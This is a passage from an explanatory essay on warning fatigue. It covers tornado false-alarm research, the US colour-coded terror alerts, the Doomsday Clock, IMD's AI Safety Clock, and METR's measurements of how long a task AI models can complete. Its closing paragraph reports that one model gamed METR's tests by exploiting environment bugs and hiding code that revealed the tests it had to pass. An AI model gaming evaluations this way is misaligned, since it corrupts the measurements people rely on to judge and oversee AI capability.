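The experiments also took about two minutes, and each person saw one chart once. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually meet climate information bit by bit, and they leave open whether people would get used to yes/no data more slowly. Nobody has shown the same people a lake chart every year, or asked them weeks later what they remembered. The researchers tested no other subject, so the effect might also be specific to climate. For indicator fatigue, the lack of repeated viewing is the most important gap, because a chart that has more effect at first could lose it just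 as fast as the other chart, or faster.

There is reason to expect people to stop noticing the yes/no chart eventually. Lake Champlain once froze reliably but now freezes about once in five years, according to the University of Vermont. By the measure of information used for the carbon dioxide records, a winter without ice there carries only 0.32 bits, compared with one bit when the chance of freezing was even. If that chance fell to 5%, a winter without ice would carry 0.07 bits. A yes/no record is most newsworthy while the lake is partway through the change, and after that nearly every winter adds another "did not freeze".

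## Tornado warnings and the cost of false alarms

Unlike a lake chart, a tornado warning is a prediction, and in the United States about seven in ten are false alarms. Forecasters have long worried that so many false alarms will lead people to ignore warnings of real tornadoes. Researchers can test this worry more directly than most claims about indicator fatigue, because the National Weather Service checks whether a tornado followed each warning.

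### Issuing and scoring a warning

The weather service's 122 local offices issue a tornado warning when radar, spotters or other evidence suggests that a tornado is imminent or on the ground. Each warning names an area and a period and advises people to shelter at once. Because a warning is a yes/no statement, a forecaster who is nearly certain sends much the same message as one who thinks a tornado is only fairly likely.

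Afterwards the service sorts the results into hits (a warning and a tornado), false alarms (a warning but no tornado) and misses (a tornado but no warning). Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, give the formulas for two of its main scores:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

probability of detection = hits / (hits + misses)

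The false-alarm ratio is the share of tornado warnings that are not followed by a tornado. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) put the national ratio at 76% for 2003, 74% for 2004 and 77% for 2005. Trainor and colleagues give 74% for the five years to January 2014. The latest official assessment is Bewley, Brinson and colleagues' *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (2025), written for the Commerce Department's inspector general. It found that the service had met its goal for the ratio in nine of the twelve fiscal years from 2011 to 2022. The goal now allows up to 71% of warnings to be false alarms.

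Lim, Liu and Egnoto explain in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) that a warning also counts as false if the tornado touched down outside the named area or period, or if the service could not confirm one. A family that watched a funnel cloud pass a mile outside the warned area might not consider the warning a false alarm.

### Casualties where the ratio is higher

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes from 1986 onwards in parts of the country with different false alarm ratios. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher ratios, after allowing for how strong the tornadoes were, how often they struck and how much advance warning people had. Trainor and colleagues, citing a 2006 paper by Simmons and Sutter, put the increase at 29% to 40%, but don't say how much higher the ratio had to be to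 produce it.

This is the most serious evidence for a false-alarm effect because it concerns people who were hurt, but it is indirect. As Simmons and Sutter acknowledge, casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, such as housing type. The service's parent agency told the inspector general that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, so a handful of storms can strongly influence any estimate of fatalities.

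### Asking people what they did

Trainor and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within about a month of 17 storms between 2008 and 2010. They compared whether people said they had done anything to protect themselves with the false-alarm ratio in each person's county. They estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

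The people interviewed didn't seem to know how common false alarms were where they lived. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was over 50% in most of the areas. In the main analysis, a county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' ratings. The ratings didn't predict what residents did in the storm either.

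The survey has weaknesses beyond its response rate of 11%. Everyone interviewed after the same storm shared one county ratio, so the survey effectively compares 17 places. The researchers included the year of the storm when they calculated each county's ratio, but their analysis left out the storm's severity. A real tornado lowers the ratio and also gives people a better reason to shelter, so the storm itself may explain part of the link between low ratios and sheltering.

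Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states in 2016. On average, respondents thought 39% of local tornado warnings were false alarms. The actual rate in their counties averaged about 87% over the previous five years, and the correlation between perceived and actual rates was almost exactly zero. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where no tornado had followed any warning in those five years.

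The actual false alarm ratio made no significant difference to whether people said they had acted on a warning. Based on the published standard errors, a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with odds of acting between 3% lower and 15% higher in one pair of surveys, and between 6% lower and 13% higher in the other. Both ranges exclude the 18% drop that Trainor and colleagues estimated, so the two teams' results conflict.

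People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising about 8% for every ten points. Lim and colleagues call this counterintuitive. People who go to the basement every time may be the ones who notice when nothing happens. People who rated warnings as more accurate were also more likely to act. The two ratings were almost unrelated, perhaps because those who paid the most attention to warnings gave high answers to both questions.

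Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied trust instead of past behaviour. According to a summary by Demuth, Lazrus and colleagues (2022), they found that people in places with higher false alarm ratios perceived more false alarms, and that this perception lowered their trust in the weather service. Lower trust went with weaker intentions to respond to a future tornado. Missed tornadoes also lowered trust.

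| Study | Measure of false alarms | Response measured | Result where false alarms were more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Actual ratio | Deaths and injuries | More casualties |
| Trainor and colleagues | Actual ratio | Action in a recent storm | Less action and less sheltering |
| Trainor and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Action in a recent storm | No significant difference |
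| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived frequency | Trust and intentions | Less trust, weaker intentions |
| Lim and colleagues | Actual ratio | Action after a past alert | No significant difference |
| Lim and colleagues | Perceived ratio | Action after a past alert | Slightly more action |

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. A person can trust forecasters less and still go to the basement, because going takes little effort. Trainor and colleagues asked about a storm a few weeks old, usually one that had produced a tornado, while Lim and colleagues asked people to recall alerts from any time, and people gradually forget what they did in a storm. The teams also worked in different places, and false alarm ratios in the Southeast were so high that they varied less, which made their effect harder to detect.

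The gap between actual and perceived ratios is easier to explain. The weather service has no routine way to tell the public that a warning was false, and it doesn't publicise local ratios, so people judge from what they happen to see. If a high ratio does make people less likely to shelter, it must do so even though they can't state the ratio, perhaps through habits formed over several false alarms. That is possible, but the surveys can't show it because none followed the same people through a run of false alarms. Trainor's team and Lim's both recommend doing that next.

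The false-alarm effect therefore seems real but probably small. When Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would change their behaviour, 44% said they would be more critical of the next warning, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen to it and follow directions. People tend to overstate how well they would behave, but the common reaction to a tornado that didn't come was relief, and anger did not rise significantly.

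### What a listener should believe after ten warnings

Probability theory can show how much trust a careful listener ought to lose. Suppose she starts with no idea how good the forecaster is, and treats every possible success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is an even prior, and it gives the first warning a one-in-two chance of being right. The method used earlier to look for breaks in a lake's freezing record gives any particular sequence of n warnings with s events the probability s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!. To find the chance that an event follows the next warning, divide the probability of the longer sequence, with one more warning and one more event, by the probability of the sequence so far:

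[(s + 1)!(n − s)!/(n + 2)!] ÷ [s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!] = (s + 1)/(n + 2).

The chance that a tornado will follow the next warning is 2/12, or about 17%, if one of the previous ten warnings was followed by a tornado, and 1/12, or about 8%, if none was.

| Warnings heard | Chance behind the next, if no event has followed | Chance behind the next, if one event has followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% |
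| 5 | 14% | 29% |
| 10 | 8% | 17% |
| 20 | 5% | 9% |
| 50 | 2% | 4% |

A single success doubles the chance, however many failures there are. Ten warnings and one tornado is also close to what people in the Southeast experience. The counties in Lim's surveys averaged about 13 warnings in five years, and a tornado followed one or two of them.

Real listeners trust warnings more than this. People in Lim's surveys thought about six warnings in ten were right, when fewer than two in ten were. Sheltering can also be sensible when the chance of a tornado is low. If sheltering causes inconvenience C and prevents harm L when the tornado comes, it is worthwhile whenever the chance exceeds C/L. At a chance of 1/12, the harm must be more than twelve times as bad as the inconvenience, and death is far more than twelve times as bad as fifteen minutes in the basement. The decision is harder for people in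 mobile homes, whom official advice tells to leave and find shelter elsewhere. For everyone, the chance that a tornado hits their own house is also much lower than the chance that one touches down in the warned area.

### Disasters that happen once, and dates that have not come

Tornado forecasters can recover from a run of false alarms because there will be more tornadoes. Someone can't recover this way after warning of a disaster that can happen only once, such as the collapse of a particular dam. While the dam stands, the record is always some number of warnings and no collapse, which keeps the warner in the middle column of the table, where trust can only fall. A careful engineer and a crank who issue the same number of warnings have the same record until the dam collapses, and by then the engineer's success can't help anyone judge another warning about it. Many public warnings about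 AI concern events of this kind. People who give such warnings have to earn trust in other ways, for instance by making smaller predictions that people can check sooner.

The rule also assumes that each warning has had its chance to come true. A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and if no tornado has occurred by then, the warning was false. A warning in 2020 that a dam will probably fail by 2040 can't be counted as a false alarm in 2030, because half of the period it covers still remains. If the warning is repeated every year, the repetitions still count as one prediction.

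Suppose a listener thinks the engineer is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the engineer is right, the dam will fail within the twenty years, with each year equally likely. If the engineer is wrong, the dam is sound. After ten quiet years, half the period in which the dam could fail has passed, so the chance that it will still fail is (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2), or 1/3. A listener who instead counted ten annual warnings as ten false alarms would put the chance at 1/12, a quarter of the correct figure. If the engineer had said the dam would fail only after 2030, the quiet years would be no evidence and the chance would still be 1/2.

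So a period without the predicted event can count against a warner, though usually by less than it feels. But the warner has to give dates. Listeners have good reason to give less weight to an open-ended warning, because no amount of quiet could count against it.

### Remedies and their results

Forecasters seem to have tried to issue fewer false alarms. Bewley and colleagues cite research suggesting that forecasters raised their threshold for issuing warnings after the disastrous spring of 2011, when a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri. The false-alarm ratio improved slightly, but more tornadoes struck without a warning and people had less time to shelter. The National Weather Service has missed its goals for detection and warning time ever since. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, Simmons still saw merit in cutting false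 alarms. Lim and colleagues concluded instead that a forecaster in doubt should issue the warning. If missed tornadoes also damage trust, as Ripberger and colleagues found, the additional misses under a higher threshold offset some of the trust gained from fewer false alarms.

Adding a probability has the best experimental support. LeClerc and Joslyn had people use forecasts of freezing weather to make decisions that affected their virtual earnings. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that false alarms made participants trust the warnings less and decide worse. Giving them the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions more than reducing the false alarms did. One reason may be that a forecast of a 30% chance is accurate if the event follows about three in ten such forecasts, so a listener who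 knows this has less cause to feel misled when nothing happens. But the experiment only tested decisions about freezing weather, and people have far less time to consider a number when a tornado is minutes away. In 2025 the weather service was working to build probabilities into the software forecasters use to write warnings. This would help forecasters decide when to warn, but would not by itself show the public a probability.

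Smaller warning areas expose fewer people to false alarms, even if forecasts don't improve. Until October 2007 the National Weather Service warned whole counties, but it now outlines the area that the storm is likely to cross. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. The official false alarm ratio barely reflects the benefit of smaller areas because it counts warnings, not the people under them. A false alarm for a tenth of a county counts the same as one for the whole county, and a tornado is more likely to miss a small area. That may be why the ratio was still 74% in the years after the change. The estimate covers the value of people's time, but not whether people who hear fewer false alarms respond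 better to the next warning.

Impact-based wording describes the damage to expect, so that a warning for a violent tornado doesn't sound like one for a weak tornado. The service attaches threat labels to some warnings and can declare a "tornado emergency", its highest alert. There is little evidence on whether this wording changes what people do. Bewley and colleagues found that the service had no data on how the public responds to its messages, and the service agreed to their recommendation that it assess how its communication affects people's actions. The strongest wording presumably loses its effect if it is used often, as alert scales do when they stay near the top.

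Explaining false alarms is the cheapest remedy and the least tested. The UCL Warning Research Centre (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism and build trust in the message and its source. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, but 35% described one that forecasters had no good reason to issue, and some of those said that forecasters had lied. A short public note after each false alarm, saying what the radar showed, might persuade some of the second group that the warning was reasonable. But people in that group were not significantly less likely to take shelter, so the note might improve the forecasters' reputation without getting more people to take shelter.

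## Scales stuck near their top: terror-alert colours and doomsday clocks

The colour-coded terrorism alert that the United States introduced on 12 March 2002 had no end date, unlike a tornado warning, which lapses within about an hour. Officials found the alert level much easier to raise than to lower. They chose the colour by judgement, on a scale with a fixed top, and experts set the Doomsday Clock and the newer AI Safety Clock in the same way. Unlike a death toll, which has no fixed maximum, these scales leave publishers little room near the top to show that things have got worse.

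### Five colours, mostly yellow

Tom Ridge, then the White House's director of homeland security, announced the Homeland Security Advisory System six months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Green stood for low risk, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe. The system ran until 20 April 2011. Officials raised the level eight times, and according to a fact sheet from the television station KVIA, it never went below yellow.

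| Raised | Lowered | Where | Days at orange or red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | 24 September 2002 | Whole country | 14 |
| 7 February 2003 | 27 February 2003 | Whole country | 20 |
| 17 March 2003 | 16 April 2003 | Whole country | 30 |
| 20 May 2003 | 30 May 2003 | Whole country | 10 |
| 21 December 2003 | 9 January 2004 | Whole country | 19 |
| 1 August 2004 | 10 November 2004 | Financial firms in New York, New Jersey and Washington | 101 |
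| 7 July 2005 | 12 August 2005 | Mass transit | 36 |
| 10 August 2006 | Still orange in November 2010 | Airlines (red for three days on flights from Britain) | More than 1,500 |

The whole country was at orange for 93 of the system's 3,326 days, just under 3%, and at yellow for the rest. The national colour never changed after 9 January 2004. In November 2010 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) still listed airlines at orange, more than four years after that alert began.

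If all five colours had been equally common, learning the day's colour would have given a reader 2.3 bits of information, by the measure used earlier for carbon dioxide records. With the colours officials actually chose, the national level gave 0.18 bits on average. On a yellow day it gave about 0.04, because anyone could have guessed the colour.

Officials also never explained what the colours meant. The presidential directive behind the system defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its gravity, but didn't say what made a risk "high" or "severe". The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen, in *Color Bind* (2007), contrast this with a government plan of January 2001 that described the intelligence needed for each level. The American Psychological Association objected in 2002 that people understand words like "low" and "severe" differently, and that one level should not mix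 probability with severity. The notice for the orange alert of May 2003 named nuclear power plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges and banks as possible targets and suggested, among other things, that businesses consider installing caller ID.

### Indifference or distrust

By 2009 many people thought the public had stopped paying attention to the alerts. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) reported that a task force reviewing the system for DHS had found "indifference" at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. People who emailed comments to the review compared the alerts to the boy who cried wolf, according to CBS News. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009), the security technologist Bruce Schneier described short-term fear followed by long-term apathy, much like Californians' attitude to earthquakes.

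None of this evidence measures attention over time. The emails came from people who cared enough to write, and "indifference" was the task force's own impression. The only survey figure is about trust, with 38% of likely voters in August 2004 believing the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. These accounts include no 2002 survey with the same question, so the figure can't show a decline in trust either.

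Shapiro and Cohen argue that the terror-alert system failed because people distrusted it. The federal government could not order states and companies to protect themselves, so it had to convince them that protection would cost less than the losses they could otherwise expect. It could do that by describing the threat, or by earning enough trust that they would act without a description. Shapiro and Cohen think the system did neither. As people came to see the alerts as political, journalists treated them less seriously, which weakened trust further.

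The problem resembles the false-alarm effect, but terrorism alerts are harder to evaluate than tornado warnings. Attackers might call off a plot when they see extra police, while a forecast has no effect on the storm. Shapiro and Cohen note that none of the eight alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. A sceptic could see eight false alarms, an official could reply that the alerts had worked, and neither could prove the other wrong.

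The task force thought the colours had worked reasonably well for government agencies and companies, which had written plans for each level, but Shapiro and Cohen concluded that state and local governments had come to ignore the system. Both could be partly right, since an agency might benefit from writing a plan and still ignore changes of colour. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60 to 80% of state and local organisations wanted more specific information about the type, place and timing of a threat.

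### Why the colour rarely came down

Officials face more blame for an attack if they have just lowered the alert level than if they have left it alone. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* relays reporting that politicians would therefore have been unlikely to choose one of the bottom colours, whatever the intelligence. Leaving the level too high does harm slowly and spreads it over many people, through police overtime and growing scepticism.

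Judging by the dates in the table, a clear occasion for lowering the level could overcome this reluctance. Officials tied several of the nationwide alerts to something temporary, such as the anniversary of the 2001 attacks, the end of the Hajj or the holiday season, and lowered the level once it had passed. They lowered the financial and transit alerts after local agencies and companies had put lasting protection in place. The airline alert stayed in force, with no such occasion for lowering it.

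The task force called this one-way movement a "central undermining feature" of the system. Its members wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways" in a summary reproduced on the website Security Debrief. They proposed that any raised level should return to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher. They also proposed that each alert should cover only the region or industry at risk, tell people what to do, and end with an explanation of what had happened to the threat.

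Three of the five nationwide alerts lasted longer than 15 days, so under this rule somebody would have had to justify extending them. If each extension also lasted 15 days, keeping airlines at orange until November 2010 would have taken about 100 separate decisions. Under the rule, the level falls if officials do nothing, so they no longer have to take personal responsibility for lowering it.

The task force split evenly on whether to keep the colours. Thomas and Ryan (2011) reported in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April* that Janet Napolitano, the homeland security secretary, would replace the colours with more specific alerts. Each alert in the new National Terrorism Advisory System has a "sunset provision", an expected end date that the secretary can bring forward or extend (Sacramento Ready, *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*).

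A warning with an end date can still become permanent through renewal. Since 2015 DHS has also published bulletins about the "continuing" terrorist threat. One took effect in November 2017, six months after another, and expired the following May. Readers who see these bulletins renewed twice a year may learn to ignore them as thoroughly as the yellow alert level. Renewal does at least require someone to review the threat and write down why the warning should continue.

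### The Doomsday Clock

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to warn the public about nuclear weapons. Two years later they introduced the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for the destruction of civilisation. They set it at seven minutes to midnight, according to *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board, a panel of experts, now decides every year whether to move the hands. The board judges the overall state of the world and has no formula for converting warheads or temperatures into minutes.

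The Doomsday Clock's hands have moved both ways. They were furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, when the Cold War ended and the United States and the Soviet Union signed an arms reduction treaty. They also moved back from five minutes to six in 2010 (Levy, 2026, *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight*). Since then the board has either moved them closer to midnight or left them in place.

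| Year of move | From | To | Size of move | Share of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 seconds | 17% |
| 2015 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 120 seconds | 40% |
| 2017 | 3 minutes | 2½ minutes | 30 seconds | 17% |
| 2018 | 2½ minutes | 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 20% |
| 2020 | 2 minutes | 100 seconds | 20 seconds | 17% |
| 2023 | 100 seconds | 90 seconds | 10 seconds | 10% |
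| 2025 | 90 seconds | 89 seconds | 1 second | 1% |
| 2026 | 89 seconds | 85 seconds | 4 seconds | 4% |

The Bulletin began stating the time in seconds in 2020. At first this kept the moves about as large as before in proportion to the time left, but the two most recent are much smaller, both in seconds and in proportion. On a clock face, the 2026 move would turn the minute hand by 0.4 degrees, compared with 6 degrees for a full minute. If people feel the remaining time as the Weber–Fechner law describes, the 2015 move from five minutes to three had a felt size of k ln(5/3), or 0.51k, and the 2026 move from 89 seconds to 85 had a felt size of k ln(89/85), or 0.05k, about a tenth as much.

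The announcement also makes news because the clock has never been closer to midnight. That has been true of every annual setting since 2020, whether or not the hands moved. Like each May's carbon dioxide record, this news becomes easier to predict each time it is repeated.

凤凰网 reports that the yearly decision on the Doomsday Clock often attracts media attention around the world, and its own article used the 85-second figure in a headline eight months after the announcement. This is evidence that editors still find the number useful, but not that readers worry more or act differently. Testing that would take surveys before and after the clock moves, preferably in years when the hands move by different amounts.

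### The critics and the Bulletin's reply

The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the clock in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) as a propaganda stunt that does not follow objective measures of nuclear security. The clock's history gives critics some support. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed it, said she chose seven minutes to midnight because it looked good. The hands stayed there throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war.

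The Bulletin can answer the point about Cuba fairly easily. The crisis lasted less than two weeks, and the clock, which experts reset at most once a year, is meant to track slower changes. But that means it can't warn people when to take shelter.

A harder objection is that the clock's settings are difficult to compare over time, because it began as a measure of nuclear danger and now also covers climate change, biological threats and disruptive technology. For 2026 the board cited the nuclear arms race, weak climate policy, the use of AI in defence and disinformation, and "mirror life", synthetic organisms built as molecular mirror images of natural ones, according to Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026). 凤凰网 takes the 85-second setting to mean that the experts think humanity is in more danger than at the tensest point of the Cold War, though some of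 the difference may come from counting more dangers. Readers also can't learn from a single time which danger grew, just as they couldn't learn from a single colour whether an attack had become more likely or would be worse.

Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, says the clock "does not predict the future" but "illuminates our current reality", and that it has moved back before and can again. Because the clock makes no forecast that could fail, the Bulletin is protected from the charge of crying wolf. But nobody can check a warning that gives no date, or find out whether 85 seconds to midnight was a better reading than 89 or 200.

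Daniel Holz, a physicist who chairs the board, was asked about researchers who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 10%. He welcomed the world finally being able to discuss such risks. On this view the clock succeeds if it gets people talking, even if its scale is arbitrary. But if the whole point of the clock is to keep people's attention, shrinking moves and yearly records would be a bigger problem for the Bulletin than an error of a few seconds.

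### The AI Safety Clock

IMD, a business school in Lausanne, launched the AI Safety Clock in September 2024, modelled on the Doomsday Clock (IMD, 2024). Midnight is the point at which "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning a highly capable system that acts without human oversight, could do humanity significant harm. IMD's researchers assess AI systems' sophistication (how well they reason and solve problems), autonomy (how far they operate without human input) and execution (how far they can act on the physical world, including infrastructure, social networks and weapons).

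The researchers combine expert judgement with a proprietary dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, according to IMD's *AI Safety Clock* page. They also consider laws and companies' safety policies. They have moved the clock four times, always forward. IMD (2025) called the four-minute move in September 2025 its largest up to then, and IMD (2026) announced the latest move in March 2026. The clock still stood at 18 minutes to midnight in early September 2026.

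| Date | Minutes to midnight | Move | Share of the remaining time | Further moves of that size before midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | | | |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 | 10% | 8.7 |
| February 2025 | 24 | 2 | 8% | 12 |
| September 2025 | 20 | 4 | 17% | 5 |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 | 10% | 9 |

The clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months. At that pace it would cover the remaining 18 in about 29 months and reach midnight around August 2028. Including the six months without a change up to September 2026 slows the average and puts midnight near the end of 2029. These dates show how soon IMD would have to change how it moves the clock to keep it from reaching midnight. They aren't forecasts of what AI will do, and IMD says it isn't predicting a date.

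IMD's reasons for moving its clock are hard to tell apart. When it moved the clock four minutes in September 2025, it said that AI agents had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment". When it moved the clock another two minutes in March 2026, it used the same phrase to describe the six months since. The March announcement also discussed chip deals, job cuts and women's exposure to automation, which have little obvious connection with an uncontrolled AI system. A reader cannot work out from either announcement how many minutes a given event is worth.

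In March, IMD named developments that might move the clock next, including agents that operate continuously across organisations with minimal human oversight, models that plan over longer periods or coordinate with other AI systems, and a larger role for AI in military decisions and critical infrastructure. Naming these in advance improves on the terror-alert colours. It would help more if IMD also defined "minimal" oversight and said how far each development would move the hands.

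### Running out of scale

All three scales started well above the bottom. DHS's predecessor office set the terror-alert scale at yellow, with only two colours above it. In *I Launched the AI Safety Clock*, Michael Wade described the IMD clock's opening setting of 29 minutes to midnight as "about halfway there", which implies a scale of one hour. On the same scale, the Doomsday Clock was already 88% of the way to midnight when it first appeared.

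A publisher with m minutes left who moves the hands by a minutes each time has room for m/a moves. At four seconds a year, the Doomsday Clock could move 21 more times and would stand at one second to midnight in January 2047. The publisher can avoid arriving by taking a fixed fraction f of the remaining time instead. After n moves the time left is then

m(1 − f)ⁿ,

which never reaches zero. But the moves shrink along with the time. If the Bulletin kept taking 4.5%, as it did in 2026, the clock would stand at 34 seconds after twenty more moves, and the next one would be a second and a half.

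Each move of the clock could cut a larger fraction of the remaining time. If the publisher halved that time whenever the danger doubled, each halving would feel as large as the one before under the Weber–Fechner law. But starting from 85 seconds, seven halvings would leave less than a second. The publisher would also need a measure of danger that can double, and none of these scales has one.

A publisher who doesn't want to make smaller moves can stop moving the indicator, as officials in effect did when they left the airline alert at orange. That left only red for a worse threat to flights, and passengers could not tell from a permanent orange whether this week was more dangerous than last. The publisher can also redefine the scale. The 2009 task force wanted to make "guarded" the normal state and cut the five levels to three. This would have given the ordinary threat a calmer name and made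 "elevated" unusual again, but the new levels would not have been comparable with those of earlier years, and anyone who missed the change might have thought the country had become safer.

Moving a clock back is the only way to regain room on its scale without redefining anything, and it makes the next forward move more newsworthy. Wade says effective regulation could slow or even reverse the AI Safety Clock. The European Union began enforcing parts of its AI law in the period before the March 2026 reading, but the clock still moved forward. Two of its three dimensions, sophistication and autonomy, describe what AI systems can do, and developers rarely lose an ability once they have built it. The third, execution, is partly a matter of choice, since a government can withdraw AI from weapons or power grids. So the clock can turn back only if controls and withdrawals outweigh the growth in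 capability.

Expiry dates would not solve this. An alert about a plot against an airport can sensibly lapse after 15 days without fresh intelligence, because plots end. An AI system's ability to attack a power grid doesn't go away when there is no news about it, so a clock that moved back on schedule would mislead people about the danger. An expiry date could suit a warning about a particular gap, such as a safeguard that a company has promised but not yet installed.

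## AI measures that climb: task length, declared risk levels and incident counts

The experts who set the AI Safety Clock have no fixed rule for moving its hands, but other AI measures follow clearer rules. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, assigns risk levels to its own models. Two public databases count harmful events that involve AI systems. All these figures have climbed, so people could tire of any of them.

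### How METR measures task length

METR gives AI models a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. It also pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. Training a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time a person needs for it. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

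For a task that takes a person time t, such a curve gives the chance of success as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵝ),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h divided by 4 to the power 1/β. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts that figure at 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the company Anthropic. Its 50% time horizon is at least 16 hours. If it were exactly 16, β would be 1, and the same curve would put the 99% time horizon at 16 hours divided by 99, or about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, to measure it accurately. But the calculation gives an idea of how much the headline number depends on the choice of 50%.

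METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. People often misread the time horizon as how long an AI system can work by itself.

### From 3.5 minutes to 16 hours

In January 2026 METR recalculated its estimates with a larger suite of 228 tasks, and the first five rows of the table come from that revision (METR, 2026). The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Ajeya Cotra (2026), an AI risk researcher who now works at METR.

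| Model | 50% time horizon | Range of uncertainty | Doublings since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 4.1 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 0.6 |
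| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 1.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours | | at least 0.4 |

That is about eight doublings in a little over three years. The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and might have sped up since 2024. The January revision gave a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The time horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year at the slowest of the revised rates and 17-fold at the fastest.

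METR has also changed figures it had already published. The new suite raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, though the model was the same. If the Weber–Fechner law applies, a 55% rise feels almost two-thirds as large as a doubling, so a reader could easily mistake the revision for progress. On 3 March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the January revision's figures for those models are somewhat too high. Neither change undermines the general trend, since 20% is small compared with eight doublings, but either could affect a comparison of two consecutive models.

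### A measure without a top, and a test with one

The time horizon has no maximum, so in principle it could go on doubling indefinitely, but METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the test's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, people had completed and timed only five, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

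Estimates for the best models are correspondingly uncertain. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at about the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so the apparent jump between them could be mostly noise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks the 12-hour figure did much to create an impression that progress was accelerating. He quotes METR's David Rein, who wrote on Twitter: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

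Cheating by the models also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested the same way. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, for example by hiding code in its early submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored these attempts, and that METR considered none of the values reliable. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, which is over a year of progress even at METR's fastest doubling time, and it comes entirely from how METR scored the cheating.

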